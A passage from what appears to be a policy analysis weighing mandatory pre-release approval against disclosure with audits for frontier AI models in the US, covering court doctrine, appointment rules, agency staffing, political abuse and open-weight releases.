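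The separate requirement of clear authority from Congress mostly limits what an administration can do under existing laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization before it makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. Both rulings make it harder to base an AI licensing system on an export law that does not mention AI. However, Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the *West Virginia* rule does not ordinarily apply to national security, the grounds on which the government would defend such a system.

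A new statute also has to give the power to the right official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that under the July bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. The Constitution allows such appointments only for officials who answer to a superior, and in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Supreme Court required that the superior be able to review their decisions. The secretary would therefore have to be able to overrule the under secretary, so a political appointee would have the final say on each model.

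### Mandatory approval or disclosure with audits

Requiring approval before release is easiest to justify when nobody can undo a mistake, as when a developer publishes a model's weights or hosts a model that finds serious flaws in other people's software. California and Europe both allow a safety report to arrive on the day of release, which in these cases is too late for the government to prevent the risk the report describes.

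A licence would also relieve developers of some competitive pressure. A rule that held back every American developer would remove much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reason for loosening their voluntary commitments, though Chinese developers could still release their models.

Supporters can also argue that the government already stops models when it is worried enough. Officials now improvise when they use this power, and a statute could set standards for it, require officials to give reasons, and allow appeals. Conner suggests that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override the decision.

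The main practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to set a good pass mark. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposed severe-risk evaluations and outside audits both depend on methods that do not yet exist. This weakens the case for audits too, but a poor audit produces a misleading report that other experts can dispute, whereas a poor approval test keeps a useful model off the market or gives a dangerous one the government's endorsement.

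Staffing would be a problem from the first day. OpenAI alone had four launches in the second half of 2026: GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6.2. Reviewing them one after another for 30 days each would have taken 120 of the roughly 150 days between 9 July and early December. An agency as small as CAISI would have to delay some products or approve them without a proper examination. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could start earlier because they would work inside the companies, but the government would have to compete with those companies for the same small pool of experts.

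Politicians could also use approval to favor allies and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's release while allowing a release by a rival in which the president's family has invested. A federal court in California has already found that the administration retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A licensing law with a right of appeal would make an abusive refusal easier to challenge than a private phone call is now, but every developer would need the administration's consent several times a year.

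Disclosure with audits creates much less of that dependence, since a company can release its model without waiting for official approval. It also doesn't require a settled standard of safety. Congress can demand evidence now, and outsiders can use it to expose broken promises, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI's framework. The weakness of relying on disclosure alone became clear in the summer of 2026, because California's reporting duty did not cover the most serious known incident. Auditors with a right to see internal records would have a better chance of finding such problems. Licensing those auditors, as the July FRONTIER Act proposes, would address one flaw in Illinois's law, which lets companies hire any auditor they like.

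For most releases, disclosure with audits is the better choice for now, provided that the government can also stop a model in an emergency. To avoid repeating the June order, officials should have to give written reasons for any emergency order, and it should expire within weeks unless a court extends it. Requiring approval for every release would be easier to defend if evaluators could agree on reliable tests and Congress paid for enough staff to run them.

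Open weights are the hardest exception. The practical case for requiring approval is strongest there because no emergency order can retrieve a published model, but developers also have their best free-speech argument when they publish. A licence limited to models much better at hacking than any already available for download would have a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, because its supporters could point to a specific danger and developers could still publish everything else.
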